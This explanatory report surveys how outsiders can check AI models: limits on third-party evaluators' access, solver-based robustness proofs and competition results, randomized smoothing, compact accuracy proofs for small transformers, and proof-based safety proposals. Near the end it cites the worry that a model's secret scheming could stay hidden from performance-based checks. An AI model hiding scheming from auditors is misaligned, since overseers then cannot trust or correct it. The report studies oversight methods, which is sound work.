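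Outsiders who read an evaluator's report usually cannot recheck anything, so they depend on what the evaluator is allowed to publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. A spot-check certificate would reveal less than these reports, since it has to disclose only the claimed rate, the tolerance and the auditor's decision. But readers would still have to trust that the auditor chose the checks at random and reported the outcome honestly.

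Debate requires someone who knows the system well enough to point to the false step. Employees could sometimes do this for an evaluator. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx criticized the OpenAI agreements because only two of the four assessors seem to be free to talk to staff, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships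 over time.

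## Certifying robustness by solver and by random sampling

A spot-check can confirm a model's average score, but it can't show that the model never fails in a given region of inputs. The most studied claim of this stricter kind is local robustness. A classifier is robust at an input x₀ with radius r if it gives every input within distance r of x₀ the same answer as x₀. An auditor who has the network's weights can use a solver, a program that tries to prove the claim. An auditor without the weights can classify many randomly altered copies of x₀ and draw a statistical conclusion. The solver's proof has no failure probability, but finding it can take exponentially long. Sampling works for networks of any size, but it certifies either a weaker claim or a different classifier.

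### How a solver proves robustness

Take a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

Suppose the classifier labels x "safe" if y is below 1.25 and "unsafe" otherwise. At x₀ = 0, y is 1, so the label is "safe". The auditor wants to prove that the label stays "safe" for every x within r = 2 of zero. A graph would show this, since y peaks at 1 when x = 0, but nobody can graph a network with thousands of inputs.

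Solvers start with bound propagation, which carries ranges of values through the network layer by layer. If x lies between −2 and 2, then h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so y is at most 3. This bound is too loose because it combines h₁ = 3, which requires x = 2, with h₂ = 0, which requires x ≤ 0. Better methods track how each neuron depends on x. Over this range, h₁ is at most 0.75x + 1.5 and h₂ is at least 0.375x. Subtracting twice the second bound from the first cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.5, which is tighter but still not enough.

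The lines are approximations because both neurons are unstable: each is on for some inputs in the range and off for others. A stable neuron is always on or always off, so the solver can treat it as exactly linear. For an unstable neuron, the solver can branch and examine the on and off cases separately. If h₁ is off, x is at most −1, so h₂ is off too and y = 0. If h₁ is on, it equals x + 1 exactly, and because h₂ is at least x/2, y is at most x + 1 − x = 1. Both cases stay below 1.25, which completes the proof.

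If either case had remained open, the solver would have split it again on h₂. Each split replaces one problem with two, one for each phase of the ReLU, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes. With n unstable neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) say in *Reluplex* that this worst case also occurs in practice with simple case-splitting. The networks they verified, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLU neurons each, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid most of these cases by finding bounds tight enough to settle many at once. The example needed only two of four possible cases.

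### How difficulty changes with the radius

The example classifier labels every x "safe", so it is robust at any radius r, but the work needed to prove this increases with r. Plain ranges give y ≤ r + 1, which proves robustness only for r below 0.25. Straight lines prove it for r below 1.5, and any larger radius requires branching. A wider range makes more neurons unstable (h₁ becomes unstable only when r exceeds 1) and makes the straight lines fit less well.

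Most classifiers have a critical radius at each input, beyond which some alteration changes the answer. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimate this radius with a form of binary search, running the solver once for each radius they try. An ordinary binary search needs only one more run each time the error tolerance ε is halved.

Runs close to the critical radius are likely to be the slowest. Just below it, the worst output in the region almost reaches the threshold, so the solver's bounds have to be nearly exact. Just above it, a counterexample exists but may occupy a tiny part of the region. At much smaller radii, loose bounds are enough, and at much larger ones a simple attack will often find a counterexample. Bosman and colleagues obtained critical radii for 12 small classifiers of handwritten digits. Exact verification required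 too much computation to give dependable results on some networks for colour photographs and traffic signs.

### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A logic puzzle shows why. In the puzzle, each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), and each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The clause "a or not b or c" can become the neuron

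ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let the network's output be 1, minus all the clause neurons, minus each variable's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. Two more ReLU neurons per variable are enough to compute those distances. The output reaches 1 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

Let x₀ have every variable at ½, and let each variable move by up to ½. This region contains every possible solution to the puzzle, so a classifier that changes its answer when the output reaches 1 is robust at x₀ exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A method that answered every robustness question in polynomial time would therefore also solve every such puzzle in polynomial time, and so every other problem in NP.

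This rules out an efficient general solver only if P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in December 2026. Query lower bounds, such as the one for eigenvalues, do not require that assumption, but they do not apply to a solver that has all the weights.

NP-completeness is also a poor guide to how hard any particular network is to verify. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, with a limit of about 100 seconds per network (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

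### Results of the verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared solvers every year since 2020. In 2025 it had eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and nine additional ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems and an average time limit of about 140 seconds per problem.

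The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 92%. These shares slightly overstate the tools' performance, because nearly a third of the problems came from one set of very small networks. α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the rest.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the sets.

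| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
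| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Katz and colleagues studied the collision-avoidance networks. Some of the verification problems on these networks originally took days or never finished, whereas α,β-CROWN now solves many in about two seconds.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The solver proved all 18 claims about VGG-16, some of which allow changes to only a few pixels. It left more than a third of the transformer problems open, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller, with two or three layers and three attention heads. These problems allow each pixel value to change by only 1/255 of its range. Attention involves operations that, unlike ReLU, do not split into two linear cases. The organizers had also removed the transformer problems that a basic method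 could easily prove.

The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to certify. One set of problems in the competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in this set, but a simpler solver called Bright solved 68%.

To choose problems for one of the other sets, its creator ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers at different radii, outside the competition. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN certified correct answers for 66% of 10,000 test images at a radius of 2/255 per pixel value, and for 35% at 8/255. It ran out of time on 6.6% of the images at the smaller radius and 1.3% at the larger one. This would fit the idea that problems near the critical radius are hardest, but the two networks were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect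 of the radius.

### Checking the solvers

A solver may be sound in theory and still contain bugs. VNN-COMP awards ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 the organizers penalized NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 94 times and α,β-CROWN once. These include penalties for invalid or missing counterexamples as well as for false proofs.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. This result is hard to interpret because the organizers of the set had removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples, so a tool that always returned "robust" would have received the same score. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the regular sets.

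Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a solver reports that none exists, it usually provides nothing as easy to check, so readers have to trust the program. The organizers would eventually like to require machine-checkable proofs. For now, they include problems with known answers and one set designed to make counterexamples hard to find.

### Certifying the share of bad inputs

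An auditor without the weights can draw random inputs from the region around x₀ and count how many change the classifier's answer. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) calls the share of inputs that change the answer the adversarial density. The paper's tool, PROVERO, certifies that this share is below a chosen threshold, to within ε and with failure probability δ. It needs only black-box access and also works for networks whose answers are partly random.

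The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², as is usual for sampling. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, a simple version of the method needs over 55 million samples, which by the paper's estimate would take more than 1,083 GPU hours for a 152-layer image classifier. Hoeffding's formula gives about 11 million samples for the same task, so part of the 55 million comes from using a loose formula. PROVERO replaces the one precise estimate with a series of yes-or-no tests and can handle large networks within an hour.

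A tiny share of bad inputs can still be a serious weakness. Suppose an image is misclassified only when 100 particular pixels are all in the top tenth of their allowed range. If the auditor samples each pixel independently and uniformly from its range, the share of bad inputs is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and sampling will practically never find one. An attacker who can follow the network's gradient may find one quickly. Baluta and colleagues report that networks that do well on their measure also tend to resist known attacks, but caution that the measure does not give the distance to the nearest bad input.

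### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can prove that no bad input exists within a radius if the auditor certifies a different classifier from the original. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds such a classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the answer that the base classifier gives most often on copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

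Let p̲ be a lower confidence bound on the share of noisy copies of x₀ that get the most common answer. If p̲ is above ½, then with confidence 1 − δ the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the radius

r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p̲),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p̲ is below ½, the method abstains and certifies no radius, as *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes.

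The proof looks for the base classifier that would suffer most when the input moves a distance s. Among all classifiers that give the common answer on a share p̲ of the noisy copies, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Noise in any single direction has standard deviation σ, so this boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p̲) away from x₀. After the move, the share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̲) − s/σ),

which stays above ½ as long as s is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p̲). Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these shares alone, because the flat-boundary classifier would fit the same evidence and change its answer just beyond r.

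If all n noisy copies get the same answer, the zero-failure formula gives p̲ = δ^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.001, p̲ is about 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. Doubling the radius requires p̲ to be within about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of 1, which takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ copies.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Certified radius, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
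| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |
| 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 7.62σ |

The radius grows only as the square root of the logarithm of n, because a Gaussian's tail falls off quickly. As in the other sampling problems, demanding higher confidence makes little difference. With 100,000 copies, cutting δ from 0.001 to one in a million reduces the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The smaller δ is enough to certify 1,000 inputs with a combined failure probability of 0.001, although the auditor has to run the base classifier 100 million times.

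If even a few copies disagree, more sampling soon stops increasing the radius. When 99% of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 2.29σ, and further sampling cannot raise it above 2.33σ unless the observed share changes. A larger σ can extend the radius, but the heavier noise makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet photos, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. The best classifier at radius 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered images, and the best at radius 3 was right on 44%.

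Smoothing limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, while most of the competition's image problems limit the change to each pixel value separately, so the radii are not directly comparable. An ImageNet picture at the resolution used for VGG-16 has 150,528 pixel values, and changing each by 1/255 produces a change of length √150,528/255, or about 1.5. A smoothing certificate with that radius would cover every such change, along with many larger changes to fewer pixels.

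The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier. A developer who wants its protection has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the input to answer each request.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Solvers normally prove claims about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of additions and on the precision used. In standard double precision with rounding downward, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Evaluated left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

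Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier that correctly bounds a network's exact output can still fail to bound the output the deployed network computes. Interval arithmetic remains valid if the deployed network performs its additions in a fixed order and the verifier is given that order. But the guarantee fails for some inputs when parallel hardware changes the order from one run to the next. The researchers also built networks that misbehave only in particular computing environments, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

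For an ordinary network, the effect should matter mainly when the margin is small, since rounding errors can then push an output across the threshold. VNN-COMP 2026 dealt with such cases by running every reported counterexample in one fixed software version. A counterexample that met the output conditions only to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earned full points but could not overturn another tool's proof, so two tools could give opposite answers to the same problem and both earn points.

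Sampling largely avoids this gap because the auditor can run the network on the same hardware and software as the deployed version. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also allows the base classifier's answers to vary at random, though it assumes exact Gaussian noise. For solvers, Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible remedy because its rounding error has a known limit.

### What can be specified for a language model

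Certifying robustness requires a definition of "nearby" inputs. For images, the distance between pixel values works reasonably well, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. safeNLP, the set of sentence classifiers in the table, is the closest to a language model among the problem sets the competition describes. Its networks detect, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the solver checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

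The safeNLP benchmark defines "nearby" by generating rewordings of each sentence and drawing the smallest box around the resulting lists of numbers. The claim to be certified is that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN refuted 61% of these claims, but a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A proof covers the generated rewordings but possibly not others. The safeNLP paper suggests that classifiers with such proofs could screen the inputs to a larger system.

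Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a similar idea inside language models. For each word, they take the region spanned by the internal representations of its synonyms. This avoids checking every combination separately, which for twenty words with five choices each would mean about 10¹⁴ sentences. They then use a solver to bound how far a simplified stand-in for one layer can differ from the original. They work on one layer at a time because solvers can't yet handle the full model, even for GPT-2. A robustness claim for the full model would often be false anyway, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed the predicted next token in 21% of their tests.

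Smoothing works on networks of any size, but the Gaussian noise it uses can't be added directly to words. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) cites work that adapts random sampling to changes in tokens or in their numerical representations. These certificates cover only the chosen set of changes, which may leave out the rewordings an attacker would use.

The output side is also hard to specify. Unlike "the next token stays the same," "the answer is harmless" is not a precise property. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to choose a fixed test, such as a toxicity classifier or a program that looks for insecure code. A certificate then applies to that test's verdicts.

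For a fixed test, their program BEAVER bounds the probability that a model's answer to one prompt passes. It explores a tree of possible answers, like the one Nazeri and colleagues searched for harmful branches, and always extends the most probable unfinished answer. The finished answers that pass give a lower limit on the probability, and those that fail give an upper limit. Both limits are certain at every step. Wadhwa and colleagues could use BEAVER on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters because it needs only the token probabilities, not a proof about individual neurons.

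Certifying a prompt as risky can take less work than certifying it as safe. Suppose a prompt counts as safe if the model's answer passes with a probability of at least 90%. BEAVER can then certify a prompt as risky once it finds failing answers with a total probability of just over 10%, but to certify it as safe it has to find passing answers that total 90%, which may be impractical for long answers. The main results therefore concern risky prompts. BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many of them as a sampling method with the same budget. Wadhwa and colleagues also drew random prompts from a collection in which adversarial instructions surround each request. For every model and task they tested, at least 42% of such prompts were risky, with 95% confidence.

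## Proving accuracy bounds for small transformers

Unlike a robustness certificate, which covers only the inputs near a given one, a claim about accuracy covers every input a network can receive. Running the network on all of them would prove the claim, but the number of inputs soon becomes enormous. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs based on an account of how the network works, and measured how much accuracy each proof could certify.

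### The largest of K numbers

Gross and colleagues trained transformers with one layer and a single attention head to output the largest number in a list of K whole numbers from 0 to 63. For K = 4, they trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible lists.

All 151 transformers work in much the same way. The attention head gives any number n about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give n − 1, and then copies whatever it attends to. In the list 12, 5, 40, 7, nearly all the weight falls on 40.

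A proof here consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument, written once, that the bound holds for every network with this architecture. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of operations the program performs. The gap between the true accuracy and the certified bound corresponds to ε.

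The brute-force program runs all 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists and returns the exact accuracy.

A shorter "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Consider lists whose largest number is 40 and whose last number is 7. If the network answers 40 when the remaining numbers are all 12s and when they are all 5s, it must also answer 40 when they are a mixture of the two. The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It counts a list as wrong if the network could fail on any of these simpler lists in some order, so it certifies less than the true accuracy.

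The other 100 proof strategies avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They use the fact that numbers well below the largest get little attention, and assume that each of these smaller numbers does as much harm as the worst of them could.

The table shows the averages for lists of 4 and 20 numbers. The vocabulary size, v, is 64, and the network width, d, is 32.

| Proof | Growth in operations | Operations, K = 4 | Certified, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Certified, K = 20 |
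|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(K+1)·K·d | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% | 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ | 99.5% (estimated) |
| Cubic | v³K² | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% | 5.4 × 10⁸ | 88.4% |
| Best subcubic | v²K² + v²d | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 56.1% |

For K = 4, the cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The subcubic proof reduces the operations by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by another 25 points. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the leading term of the operation count by 32 for brute force, 8 for the cubic proof and 4 for the subcubic proof. At K = 20, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof runs in under two minutes.

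An auditor who can accept some chance of error can use sampling, which takes far less computation than any of these proofs. By the zero-failure formula, correct answers on all 63 randomly sampled lists certify an accuracy of at least 95.3% with 95% confidence, and a typical network from the study would pass that test about 95% of the time. The cubic proof has no failure probability δ, but its upper limit on the error rate is 4.7%, almost 60 times the true rate.

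### Why small errors add up

Short proofs give weaker bounds when they compute the worst case for each part of a network separately. Suppose two parts contribute k and −k to a score, where k depends on the input and lies between 0 and 10. The contributions always cancel, but a proof that bounds each part alone has to allow for a total as low as −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average of one part into the other before taking worst cases. Without that step, the best subcubic proof would certify an accuracy of 35% instead of 70%.

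Errors that follow no known pattern are harder to bound. In one network, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7. After Gross and colleagues subtracted the main patterns from the scores, the remainder could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, too little to matter much. But the remainder is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out takes about v²d operations. Multiplying together only the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector gives a limit of 43. A method whose running time is proportional to the number of weights gives 97, about the effect of raising a number by 14. With that limit, the proof can't rule out that the network pays more attention to a 26 than to a 40, and the network's certified accuracy falls from 64% to 29%.

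The four remaining matrices look like random noise. Their errors mostly don't align, but a proof that doesn't multiply the matrices has to allow for the case where they do. The product of layer norms overstates a deep network's sensitivity for the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such noise stays small, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks.

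Among proofs of the same length, the certified accuracy tended to be higher when the proof described the network more accurately, meaning that the network's attention scores were closer to the simple pattern the proof assumes.

### Other tasks and larger networks

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. They found that its 512 neurons approximate an integral, each supplying one rectangle under a curve. From this they derived an upper bound on the approximation error without running the model on the possible inputs. The bound was 48% to 70%, depending on the component, while the true error was 3% to 5%. The bound applies to the output of one layer and does not limit the error of the whole network.

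In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) certified the accuracy of networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their verification program builds an idealized network that exactly follows the proposed explanation of how the real one works. The idealized network is so symmetrical that checking it on one input establishes its accuracy on all of them. The program then bounds how far the real network departs from the idealized one. This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force.

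The program certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for about half. Inspection showed that many of the networks it failed on did not fit the explanation. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network yielded a bound of 0% in every case, although experiments that altered the networks' internals had not refuted it. A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation, because Wu and colleagues may have allowed for worse cases than necessary.

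In all these studies, people had to work out an explanation and a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a more automatic route, using a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations in every layer with one shared list of features. The proof follows the error of this description from layer to layer:

error after layer l ≤ Lₗ · (error after layer l − 1) + new error,

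where Lₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant. The errors again multiply. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gives a meaningful bound within a single layer but none for the whole model.

Among these studies, the largest transformer with a non-trivial proved bound on its overall accuracy has about 12,600 parameters. The model finds the largest of 10 numbers from a vocabulary of 128, and the cubic proof certifies an accuracy of 88% on average. Solvers have proved claims about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each claim concerns small changes to one image.

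### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating what noise typically does, instead of the worst it could do, may avoid compounding errors. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is developing estimates of this kind. Its post *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if all three conditions hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three rates takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

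The group's more modest "matching sampling principle" holds that for every network there is an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights, from which an algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling in the same computing time. The algorithm must reason from the network's structure. If it runs the network on 100 inputs and the output is 1 each time, it may not assume, as a sampler would, that other inputs behave the same way. The group has no formal definition of this requirement, and *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the research, presents the principle as a conjecture.

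*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that the idea works for wide networks of simple layers with random weights. The method estimates the average output without running the network, and is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes untrained networks as part of the "base case", with trained networks still to come.

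These estimates give up the guarantee. A compact proof can only understate accuracy, and a bound from random sampling fails with a known probability δ, but an estimate that assumes independence can be wrong in either direction by an unknown amount. This matters most for failures that someone has hidden or that training has concealed. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that a useful explanation must cover a model's secret scheming, even though the scheming contributes nothing to measured performance, while leaving out many other details that are also irrelevant to performance. An ARC researcher later replied that the group had much clearer answers in 2026, but did not promise that they would reassure critics.

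### Proof as a basis for AI safety

Supporters of proof-based safety want guarantees that cover untested inputs and that a model cannot evade by recognizing a test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls for a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. The first two are trivial for the number task, where the world model treats all lists as equally likely and the specification is to output the largest number.

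For a chatbot, both are hard to write down, partly because harmfulness has no complete formal definition. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), adds that a proof applies to a description of the world, and that nobody can model or measure bodies and societies precisely enough for such a proof to strongly guarantee what will happen. Supporters can answer that a world model may include its own uncertainty, and that a narrow claim about a well-understood machine needs much less detail.

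The remaining dispute is about scale. Gross and colleagues note that engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, none comparable to a large transformer. They consider it an open question whether their approach can scale, and think this depends largely on whether researchers can learn to explain large models faithfully. Tegmark and Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), expect AI to do much of this work, because people can check a machine-written proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

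### What AI-written proofs change

Finding proofs has become much cheaper. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-open problems, all with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs*, 2026). OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 each, though Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say what it spent on failed attempts.

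In October it released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result was about 11 times that.

If AI systems could write proofs with little effort, experts might not need to devise a new argument for every task and architecture. An AI system could also search for better explanations of a network, and so find a proof that is shorter and gives a tighter bound. The cubic proof is an example of how much a good idea can shorten a proof.

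The effort of finding a proof is separate from the proof's length. Brute force needs no ingenuity, but at K = 20 it takes 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ operations. A cleverer author can replace it only if a shorter proof exists, and one may not. For example, robustness claims can be built from logic puzzles so that each claim is true exactly when its puzzle has no solution. Unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no system of efficiently checkable proofs can prove all of these claims in a length polynomial in the size of the puzzle. Even where short proofs exist, Yip and colleagues take the minimum time for a proof about a network to be proportional to its number of parameters, so the minimum rises as models grow.

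Query lower bounds hold for a different reason. If two models could both have given the answers an auditor has seen, no valid argument from those answers alone can certify one and not the other. A better mathematician, human or AI, would face the same limit because they would have the same information. The auditor needs more queries, an assumption, or access to the weights, and that access becomes more useful when proofs take less work to produce.

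Someone also has to check that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed this for the October results as a whole. One of those results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, leaves little room for error because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition. A theorem that a language model is safe would have to include billions of weights, a distribution of requests and a definition of harm, and no standard library contains the last two.
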